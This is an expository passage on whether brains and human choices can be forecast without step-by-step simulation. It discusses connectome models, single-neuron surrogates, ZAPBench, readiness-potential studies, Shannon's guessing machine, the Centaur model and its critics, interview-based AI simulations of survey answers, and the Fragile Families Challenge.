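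Other groups have used the fly's own wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* built an artificial network with the structure of the fly connectome that made a simulated fly start walking, go straight and turn. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) adds the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and uses no training. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, it includes the connections with the rest of the body that earlier maps omitted.

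Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986, but models still reproduce only a little of its behaviour. The most detailed model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, together with 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid. It reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

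Prediction is difficult partly because wiring doesn't determine activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what one would expect from the wiring, because neurons also communicate through molecules released outside synapses.

In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without building in the worms' biology. Given a worm's recent neural activity, the networks could predict the next 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or up to about 20 seconds. The error shrank steadily with more training data. Extrapolating this trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Their estimate assumes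 that noise or missing information won't stop the improvement first.

*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that generates a worm's movements from recordings of its neural activity. The model infers which behavioural state the worm is in, such as crawling forwards, and then generates the body shapes typical of that state. It reproduces the movements well, but it uses neural activity recorded during those same movements, so it is closer to decoding them than to forecasting them.

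### A surrogate for one neuron

The most direct comparison between a simulation and a surrogate concerns a single neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London started with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. A real neuron of this kind receives thousands of inputs along its branches, where they can strengthen or cancel each other before reaching the cell body. The simulation solves thousands of equations to follow this process. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network on the simulation's inputs and outputs to predict, for each millisecond, the cell body's voltage and whether the neuron would fire.

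The network that did this well had seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. For spikes it scored 0.9911, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, the network gave a higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time.

The network can still make mistakes with that score, because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second and the network wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the other milliseconds, it predicts about two false spikes for every real one. Some of these may be only a millisecond or two from a real spike.

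Beniaguev and colleagues report that the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation. A forum summary of the first version, also titled *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, puts the speed-up at about 2,000 times.

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let through more current when the voltage around them is already high, so that neighbouring inputs reinforce each other. Without these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was just as accurate. Even with them, seven layers may not be necessary. Beniaguev and colleagues stress that the size of their network is only an upper limit, since their training might have missed a smaller one. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers did almost as well as seven in Beniaguev and colleagues' own results. Human neurons seem to need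 more layers than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found that networks of any given depth imitated a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat one.

For a single neuron with known input, this is a shortcut because the network uses only a short stretch of recent input. For a very simple model neuron, 80 milliseconds was enough, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* used 350 milliseconds for a cortical one. The neuron's voltage an hour from now therefore depends almost entirely on the input it receives in the fraction of a second before then, so a forecaster who has that input can ignore the rest of the hour.

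In a brain, however, the input comes from thousands of other neurons, whose activity the forecaster must also predict. If surrogates replaced all of them, each would need the others' spikes at every millisecond, so the network would still have to run step by step. Each step would take much less computation, so Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, expect surrogates to make simulations of large circuits practical. But the simulation would speed up only by a constant factor, which would not make the circuit reducible.

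### The mouse's visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues applied the surrogate method to living animals. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the mice watched videos. Their model, an artificial neural network, predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye direction, pupil width and running speed, without using the wiring between the neurons.

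The researchers first trained the central part of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the rest of the network to each new mouse. To reach a median score of 0.65 on new videos, this shared model needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from each mouse, while models trained only on that mouse needed more than an hour. The shared model also did better on moving dots, flashing dots and other artificial patterns, although its training had included only natural videos.

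The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given how much the same neuron's activity varies when the same video plays again. The square of the score is roughly the share of repeatable variation that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42%. For another set of recordings, the median scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, or about 34% to 58%.

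Dividing by the noise ceiling is a fair way to score a model, since no model can predict noise from the video. But the noise also limits how well anyone can forecast what a neuron will do on one particular occasion.

The model also needs data from the period it predicts. It predicts the response to a video using that video and the mouse's eye movements and running from the same period. To predict the next ten seconds, Wang and colleagues would need to know in advance what the mouse would see and do.

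### Half a minute of a zebrafish brain

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets a true forecasting task. Its data come from one six-day-old zebrafish larva, which is transparent, so a microscope could record nearly its whole brain at once. The recording covers 71,721 neurons for about two hours, with one image every 0.914 seconds. The fish's head was fixed, but it could move its tail, and it saw nine kinds of moving or changing scenes. Given either 4 or 256 images (about four seconds or four minutes), a program has to predict the activity of every neuron in the next 32 (about half a minute).

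Lueckmann and colleagues compared several artificial networks with two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response to the same part of the same scene in earlier repetitions. The second method uses the schedule of what the fish will see, which a forecaster outside a laboratory wouldn't have.

The networks usually did better than both simple methods, but they lost much of their advantage as they predicted further ahead. With four seconds of history, only 53 of 120 network results beat the second simple method at the end of the half minute. Four minutes of history improved the later forecasts, and the networks beat that method more consistently.

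For forecasts up to ten pictures ahead (about nine seconds), the first simple method worked best when it averaged the last four pictures. For longer forecasts, Lueckmann and colleagues got better results by averaging the last 128, or nearly two minutes. Beyond about nine seconds, then, a neuron's general level of activity was a better guide than its most recent activity.

With the longer history, a program that forecast each neuron only from its own past did about as well as programs that could combine information from all the neurons. The programs were therefore mostly extrapolating each neuron's trend separately, whereas a simulation would follow how neurons affect each other. With the shorter history, a program that processed the raw video did best, especially at predicting the next frame.

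*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI system that writes forecasting programs, tests them and improves the best ones. One of its programs beat all the earlier methods except at predicting the next picture, and another beat them at that too. Some of the original error was therefore due to the methods rather than to unpredictability in the fish.

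*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 when predicting each neuron's probability of firing one step ahead from four seconds of history. A low error is easy to reach when neurons are mostly quiet. If a neuron fires in 1% of the steps, a program that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.01. The paper also reports that predicted and actual firing rates agree closely, which is more informative, but a program could achieve that too by learning each neuron's average rate.

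These forecasts can fail for many reasons. The fish's brain may be partly random, and the recordings leave out smells, touch and most chemical signals. Taking a picture only every 0.9 seconds blurs separate spikes together. Two hours of one fish may be too little to learn from, or the programs may be poor. Irreducibility is another possible reason, but the size of an error doesn't show its cause. Lueckmann and colleagues don't know the noise ceiling for this task, so nobody can say how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

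Each of these studies, from the fly to the fish, shows only how well one method worked, so none of them tests for the absence of a shortcut. A more relevant experiment could use a model such as Shiu and colleagues' fly brain, in which everything is known and the input can be the same in every run. Researchers could train surrogate models to predict its state after one second, ten seconds and 100 seconds, and measure how much computation an accurate prediction takes. If the computation hardly grew with the length of the prediction, that would be a shortcut for the model. If it grew as fast as the computation needed to run the model itself, an untried method might still work, as with the failed searches for a shortcut in Rule 30.

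### Whether a simulation could finish first

Even if the only way to predict a brain is to simulate it, a fast enough simulation could reach the result before the brain does. A computer chip can carry out a simple operation in less than a nanosecond, about a million times faster than a neuron responds, but the brain's neurons all work at once and the chip has to simulate all of them.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a simple model of a mouse's brain in real time takes about 100 trillion calculations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single graphics processor was already fast enough in 2025, but the largest had only 0.288 terabytes of memory. The work therefore has to be divided among several processors, which must exchange spikes quickly enough to keep up with real time. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors, rather than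 calculation speed, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report* (2025) gives about 70 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a human, roughly 1,200 times as many. If a human neuron took no more computation to simulate than a mouse neuron, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 120 quadrillion calculations a second. The fastest supercomputers can do several times that many, so by this count a simulation could run faster than the brain itself, if the machine could also store and move the data.

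The answer changes if the details inside neurons matter. Beniaguev and colleagues' surrogate for one neuron has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. If it uses each parameter once per millisecond, it needs about nine billion multiplications a second, at least 2,000 times as many calculations as the simple model of a neuron. Running it for 86 billion neurons would take several hundred times more calculations per second than the fastest supercomputer can do. Smaller surrogates might reduce this a lot. Large detailed simulations are already possible at lower speeds or for smaller brains. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, including the inner structure of its neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

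To be useful as a forecast, a simulation also has to make up for the time it takes to measure the brain. Suppose it runs s times as fast as the brain, and that measuring the brain and loading the data takes m seconds. A forecast of the state h seconds after the measurement is then ready

h − h/s − m

seconds before the event. With h = 10, s = 5 and m = 3, it comes five seconds early. At real-time speed (s = 1), it always comes too late. The simulation also has to include whatever the eyes and ears will receive in those ten seconds. A ringing telephone that the forecaster didn't expect would send the real brain in a different direction.

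### One extra spike

Small errors may ruin an exact forecast well before computing power becomes the problem. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), Michael London and four colleagues used electrical recordings from the cortex of living rats to calculate that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. They also detected a small rise in the firing of the surrounding network after a single spike.

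If each of those spikes had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes after the second round and about 17 million after the fifth. Each round takes only milliseconds, so a difference of one spike could change the detailed activity of much of the cortex in well under a second. The real growth must slow down, since neurons share many of their targets and inhibition suppresses some of the activity. But a forecaster who wanted to predict every spike correctly would still have to start with almost no errors.

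London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by several millivolts independently of any stimulus. They called this variation pure noise and argued that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, the number of spikes over a longer period, rather than on the exact timing of spikes. Firing rates are much less sensitive to one spike more or less. If they are right, the rates that matter for behaviour could be predictable even when individual spikes aren't.

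The more recent *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* suggests that the effects of a single neuron can be meaningful. The experimenters used light to add spikes to single neurons in awake, resting mice while recording many of the neurons around them. The added spikes quickly raised activity over a wide area. The experimenters could identify the stimulated neuron from the pattern of the response, even though background activity fluctuated strongly.

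Some neurons are also very reliable. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice that were feeling an object with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Anyone who knew when the whisker would touch something could predict these neurons' activity quite well. Strong outside input may keep small differences in activity from growing, while a resting brain has less input to limit them.

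The apparent randomness of spikes may not be due to chance. According to *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, single cortical neurons in a dish can fire very reliably when they receive the same input repeatedly, and much of their variability in a living brain comes from the activity of the network around them. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a simulated network whose output neurons follow a fixed rule with no randomness. Their spikes still looked as random as the clicks of a Geiger counter, even after the noisy input had stopped. Rule 30 likewise produces random-looking patterns from a fixed rule.

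Some real randomness probably remains. Lueckmann and colleagues mention that a synapse releases its chemical messengers only with a certain probability, and that molecules bind to receptors at random. No amount of computing can predict the result of such an event from the prior state of the neurons, so a full simulation does no better than a surrogate. A forecaster can at best give the correct probability of each outcome. A simulation can estimate these probabilities by running many times, and a shortcut would have to find them with much less computation.

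### Measuring the state of a brain

A simulation needs a starting state, and nobody has fully measured one in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording that captured single spikes in more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest they found covered about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or around 1% of the brain. These recordings mostly track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and most chemical signals go unrecorded. The recordings usually take one to 30 images a second, too few to separate the spikes of many neurons.

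Physics may limit how much of a larger brain scientists can record and stimulate. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, Mark Humphries considers the possibility that fully explaining behaviour would require using light to record and stimulate a large share of the neurons in a human brain. Brain tissue scatters light, so the signals from individual neurons would blur together. More light would heat the tissue and change the activity being measured, and lenses reaching deep into the brain would destroy neurons. The argument assumes that light is the only method available. Humphries also points out that scientists may learn to predict behaviour from brain activity without fully understanding the brain.

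Connections between neurons are easier to measure than neural activity, but mapping them requires a dead brain. Once a fly's brain has been sliced and mapped, nobody can check what that fly would have done next, so Shiu and colleagues had to test their predictions on other flies. This works when individuals have similar brains. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex. Two people's connections presumably differ much more, and their memories are probably stored partly in those differences.

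Combining data from several animals causes similar problems. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) explains that existing worm recordings are too small to model the whole animal, and that they come from different worms, so researchers can't easily combine wiring, molecules and activity. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a preliminary dataset with both activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva. Researchers could use it to test whether a map of a brain's wiring improves forecasts of its recorded activity, which neither the fly model nor ZAPBench's first results could show.

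## Forecasting people's choices from brain recordings and past behaviour

Predicting which of two buttons someone will press is a far smaller task than predicting the state of 86 billion neurons. Researchers have tried to predict such choices from partial recordings of brain activity, from people's past behaviour and from what they say about themselves. None of these methods follows the brain step by step, so each success shows that a choice can be predicted without simulating the person's brain. To judge a success, one has to compare the method's accuracy with that of guessing and, where possible, with the highest accuracy any predictor could reach.

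### Button presses several seconds ahead

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a stream of letters on a screen and reported after each press which letter had been showing when they made up their minds. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The researchers then trained a pattern classifier. *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains that such a program learns from examples which patterns of activity go with each decision, and that researchers test it on data it has not seen.

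*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that the classifier was right 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier used brain activity from up to seven seconds before the participants said they had decided, and the earliest signals came from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. *Free will debates* gives the lead time as seven to ten seconds, where the longer figure allows for the delay in the blood signal.

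The lead is impressive, but the amount of information is tiny. If left and right are equally likely, a choice contains one bit. A prediction that is right with probability p supplies

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of it, which is 0.029 for p = 0.6 and 0.007 for p = 0.55. Someone who switches sides on 60% of presses could be predicted just as well without a scanner, by always guessing the opposite of the last press.

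The effect doesn't seem to be a fluke. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the task with a stronger scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011) and found that the predictive patterns became more stable as the decision approached. Soon's group later found a similar result when people chose freely between two operations to perform on a pair of numbers.

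The noise ceiling for this task is unknown, because we can't return a person to the same moment to see whether the same finger moves. The low score might be due to the scanner, since each point in an fMRI image averages the activity of a great many neurons. It might also be that people have only a slight leaning seven seconds before they move, which later events often reverse, and haven't yet decided. *Free will debates* likewise points out that the early activity has more than one interpretation.

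### Single neurons and drifting noise

Electrodes inside the brain give a much sharper signal. In 2011, Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman reported recordings from 1,019 neurons in 12 patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients pressed a button when they liked and reported when they had first felt the urge to move. Many neurons in the medial frontal cortex gradually changed their firing rate before the reported urge. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that when patients chose which hand to use, firing increased more in the hemisphere opposite that hand.

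A classifier using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, one part of this region, could predict an urge with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it. Chance was 50%, because the classifier was distinguishing activity shortly before an urge from earlier activity.

This is less like a forecast than it sounds, because Fried and colleagues aligned the recordings to the reported urge afterwards. A live forecaster doesn't know that an urge is coming and has to monitor the brain continuously. Suppose a detector checks once a second, correctly classifies 80% of both pre-movement and other activity, and the person moves every 20 seconds. It will catch four out of five movements but raise nearly four false alarms for every movement.

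Lining up recordings in this way can also make a build-up appear where nothing was being prepared. For decades, neuroscientists have seen a slow change in the brain's electrical signal, called the readiness potential, that begins about two seconds before a spontaneous movement. Many took its start to be an unconscious decision or the beginning of preparation. In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that most of it is drifting noise. In their model, an activity level x changes in each short time Δt by

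(I − kx)Δt + random noise,

where I is a weak, constant push towards moving and k is a leak that pulls x back when it rises. The person moves soon after x happens to cross a threshold.

On any single occasion, x fluctuates. But every stretch of recording that ends in a movement ends with x at the threshold, so x tends to rise just beforehand. Averaging many such stretches gives a smooth ramp that looks like preparation. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* reports that the model fits the electrical recordings satisfactorily. According to *Probing for intentions*, the model also explains how long people wait before moving, though researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential means.

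If the model is right, there is a limit to how early anyone could predict the movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that, in the model, the decision comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. A forecaster who knew x exactly at an earlier time could give a better probability, but this advantage fades as the leak shrinks deviations in x. If the leak halves any deviation every second, less than 1% of it remains after seven seconds.

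The fading depends on the kind of noise. In the simplest version, the noise at each moment is independent of the noise before. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, instead used noise with long-lasting correlations, like real neural noise. Such noise is easier to extrapolate, so it would allow somewhat earlier forecasts.

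The 2012 model concerns when a person moves, whereas Soon and colleagues predicted which hand the person would use. A similar slow drift favouring one hand could produce an early, weak signal like theirs, but the model doesn't show that this happened.

### A guessing machine with 16 bits of memory

In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that predicts choices without access to the brain. According to Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine secretly predicts whether a player will move a lever left or right. It scores a point if the prediction is correct, and otherwise the player does.

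The machine sorts every moment of the game into one of eight situations, using three facts:

1. whether the player won the round before last;
2. whether the player then stayed on the same side or switched;
3. whether the player won the last round.

For each of eight situations, the machine stores whether the player stayed or switched the last two times it arose, which takes 16 bits in total. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts it again. Otherwise, it picks a prediction at random. For example, when a player loses, stays put and loses again, the machine predicts a switch if the player switched sides the last two times this happened.

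Such a small memory is useful because people who try to be unpredictable still have habits. They tend to switch sides too often, and they react to winning and losing in regular ways. Against a player who chose by tossing a coin, this machine or any other predictor would win half the rounds in the long run.

In the best-known tally against human players, a larger machine built by Shannon's colleague David Hagelbarger won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. This advantage is small but very unlikely to be luck, since the number of wins is more than six standard deviations above half. When the two machines played each other for several hours, Shannon's won about 55% of the rounds.

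A player who knows how Shannon's machine works can win three rounds out of four on average. When the last two entries for the current situation agree, the machine predicts the same behaviour again, so the player does the opposite and is certain to win. The entries then disagree, so the machine guesses the next time that situation comes up. The player repeats the latest behaviour, which wins half the time and makes the entries agree again. The program that defies its predictor in the section on theorems also works by doing the opposite of what is predicted.

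### Centaur

Centaur, a much larger predictor, is also trained on people's past choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and trained it further to predict participants' choices in 160 psychology experiments, which they had rewritten as text. This collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments concern learning and decisions, such as choosing repeatedly between options that pay out at unknown rates.

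Psychologists usually predict such choices with a small model for each kind of task. One of them, the Rescorla–Wagner model, gives each option a value V. After each reward r, it changes the chosen option's value from V to V + α(r − V), where α is a learning rate. If two options both start at 0.5 and α is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the chosen option's value to 0.75. If the person chooses that option again and gets a reward of 0, its value falls to 0.375. The model uses the difference between the two options' values to calculate the probability of choosing each one. With a typical setting for this calculation, the probability of choosing that option again is 65% after the reward of 1 and 42% after the reward of 0.

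Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tried it on experiments that were missing from Psych-101. Their score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Reversing the logarithm turns the score into a typical probability:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
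|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options, after training without three-option tasks | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | – |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row and 33% in the third. The other two rows mix questions with different numbers of possible answers, so they have no simple chance level.

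Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages the specialised models, because each used the same parameter values for every participant. Centaur is given all of a participant's earlier choices before each prediction, so it can adapt to that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that psychologists normally fit such specialised models to each participant separately.

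### What Centaur's critics found

One objection is that Centaur may ignore what the experiment is about. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it did best and either deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had just the choices. Its scores fell in every case, so it was making some use of the text.

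Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as how often people repeat or alternate their answers. That counts against Centaur as a theory of how people understand a task, but not as a forecaster, because people's habits help predict what they will do. Shannon's machine predicted people's choices from such habits with only 16 bits of memory.

A second objection, more important for irreducibility, is that the main test has Centaur predict only one choice at a time and then gives it the person's actual choice. Even Rule 30 is easy to predict one step ahead, but a shortcut would have to predict a distant choice without being given the ones in between.

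Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a task in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Suppose someone chooses the first option 55 times and then the second 45 times. A rule that predicts the previous choice again gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but if it is fed its own choices instead of the person's, it never switches.

When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur run on its own choices in this task, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama behaved more like the comparison model, although it had predicted single choices less well. Centaur also made far more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes.

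Binz and colleagues had run some tests of this kind themselves, with better results. In a task where people choose between two options for either one or six rounds, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points per choice and people earned 52.78. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how choices depended on the number of rounds left. Centaur failed to show the human pattern, even though its average score in the earlier test was close to people's.

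The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could far exceed human limits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. Bowers's test is fair if Centaur is supposed to work for any experiment that can be put into words, as Binz and colleagues claim it does. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* nevertheless calls the Psych-101 data a valuable resource.

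Binz has defended Centaur as a way to try out experiments before running them on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tested a similar use. AI agents designed 50 experiments, Centaur played 25 participants in each, and the agents built theories from the results. The paper then checked these theories against ten experiments with real people and found that they can also apply to people. This supports using Centaur for research, but it doesn't address the finding that its long sequences of choices go wrong.

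### Interviews and the noise ceiling

Centaur learns what people do in general and then adjusts to a person's last few dozen choices. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict particular people from their accounts of their own lives. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. They then answered a large set of survey questions, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, the researchers give a participant's interview transcript to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ask it to answer as that person would.

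People don't always agree with themselves, so Park and colleagues asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, participants repeated their first answer 79.5% of the time. It is common to divide a predictor's accuracy by this figure:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
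| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| A smaller model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% |

The first version of the study became widely known for an 85% in the last column. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% there, so such figures are less impressive than they sound. A more informative measure is how much of the possible improvement over that answer a method achieves. This is (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or about two-thirds, for Claude with the interview and survey, and about a twentieth for demographic facts.

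The repeat score isn't quite a noise ceiling either. Imagine a question that someone would answer "yes" nine times in ten, depending on mood. The best prediction is "yes", which is right 90% of the time. But two independent answers from this person agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. In general, if the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the best predictor scores the largest of them, while the repeat score is

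p₁² + p₂² + …

This sum is at most the largest p and at least the square of the largest p. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between the repeat score and its square root, and the same limits hold for averages over many questions. In Park and colleagues' study, the ceiling would be between 79.5% and 89%. If it is 89%, Claude achieves slightly less than half of the possible improvement.

This calculation assumes that people answer afresh each time and that their views stay the same. The repeat score is too high if people remember their first answers and repeat them, and too low as a limit on predicting those first answers if people change their minds during the two weeks.

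### Where the interviews stop helping

The interviews also improved predictions of personality traits, which were scored from 1 to 5. Predicting the average score for everyone gave a typical error of 0.65. With the interview and survey, Claude's typical error was 0.47. The participants' own scores differed by 0.30 between their two tests.

The interview and survey did not improve predictions for the economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. Claude's predictions were too close to the choices of a player who cares only about money. Training a smaller model on other people's choices lowered the error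 to 0.24, but mostly because the model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

So the method predicted what people say about themselves but failed to tell people apart when they had to act. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how those values turn into behaviour under different incentives. The survey also came right after the interview, so the good results are not forecasts of distant events. The transcript contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

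When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A person's attitudes are apparently so closely connected that many of them can be guessed from a small sample of the person's remarks.

A later test also had partial success. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared AI agents given seven demographic facts about a person with agents given roughly 175 of the person's survey answers, on questions about retirement. Using the survey answers reduced the gap between the simulated and real distributions of responses by an average of 29%. But both kinds of agent answered finance questions correctly more often than real people, who make mistakes and often say they don't know.

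### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predictions over several years have done much worse. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used data from a long-term study of families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families and included 12,942 variables, collected between the child's birth and age nine through tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children. The aim was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

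The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and withheld the rest. The 160 teams built models from the released outcomes and used them to predict the withheld ones. Because every team had the same data and the same test, a poor result couldn't easily be blamed on one team's method.

The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average),

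so 0 means no better than the average and 1 means perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11%, because √0.8 is about 0.89. An R² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%.

A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and every team had trouble with the same families. These tended to be the unusual ones, such as families that were evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the training data as 6%. A program that predicts "no eviction" for every family would therefore be correct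 about 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk.

The Challenge set no noise ceiling, since a family can't live through the same six years twice.

### Missing data, chance or irreducibility

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what had gone wrong (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Many had children whose grades were far from the best team's prediction.

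Some children's lives changed after the data ended at age nine. A girl called Bella in the paper had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella started to fail at school. A boy called Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. During the term those grades covered, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered.

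In other cases the survey had missed something or recorded it too coarsely. Lola did better than predicted, and the survey did not record the elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. She had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the worst answer available, but the two physically fought and her mother sometimes threw her out.

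Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error into two parts. "Irreducible error" is the variation among people whose recorded data are identical. If two such children have averages of 2 and 4, the best prediction for both is 3, which is wrong for each of them. "Learning error" is the difference between the prediction and the true mean for such a group, and it arises because there are too few examples to learn from. Even if all 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, but the teams had data on only about 2,000 families.

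Their irreducible error measures what the data leave out, so adding the right variable would reduce it. Wolfram's computational irreducibility is unrelated, and remains even when the data are complete. If a family's future followed from the recorded variables by a rule as intricate as Rule 30, the irreducible error would be zero. The poor predictions would all be learning error, since no program could work out the rule from 2,000 examples.

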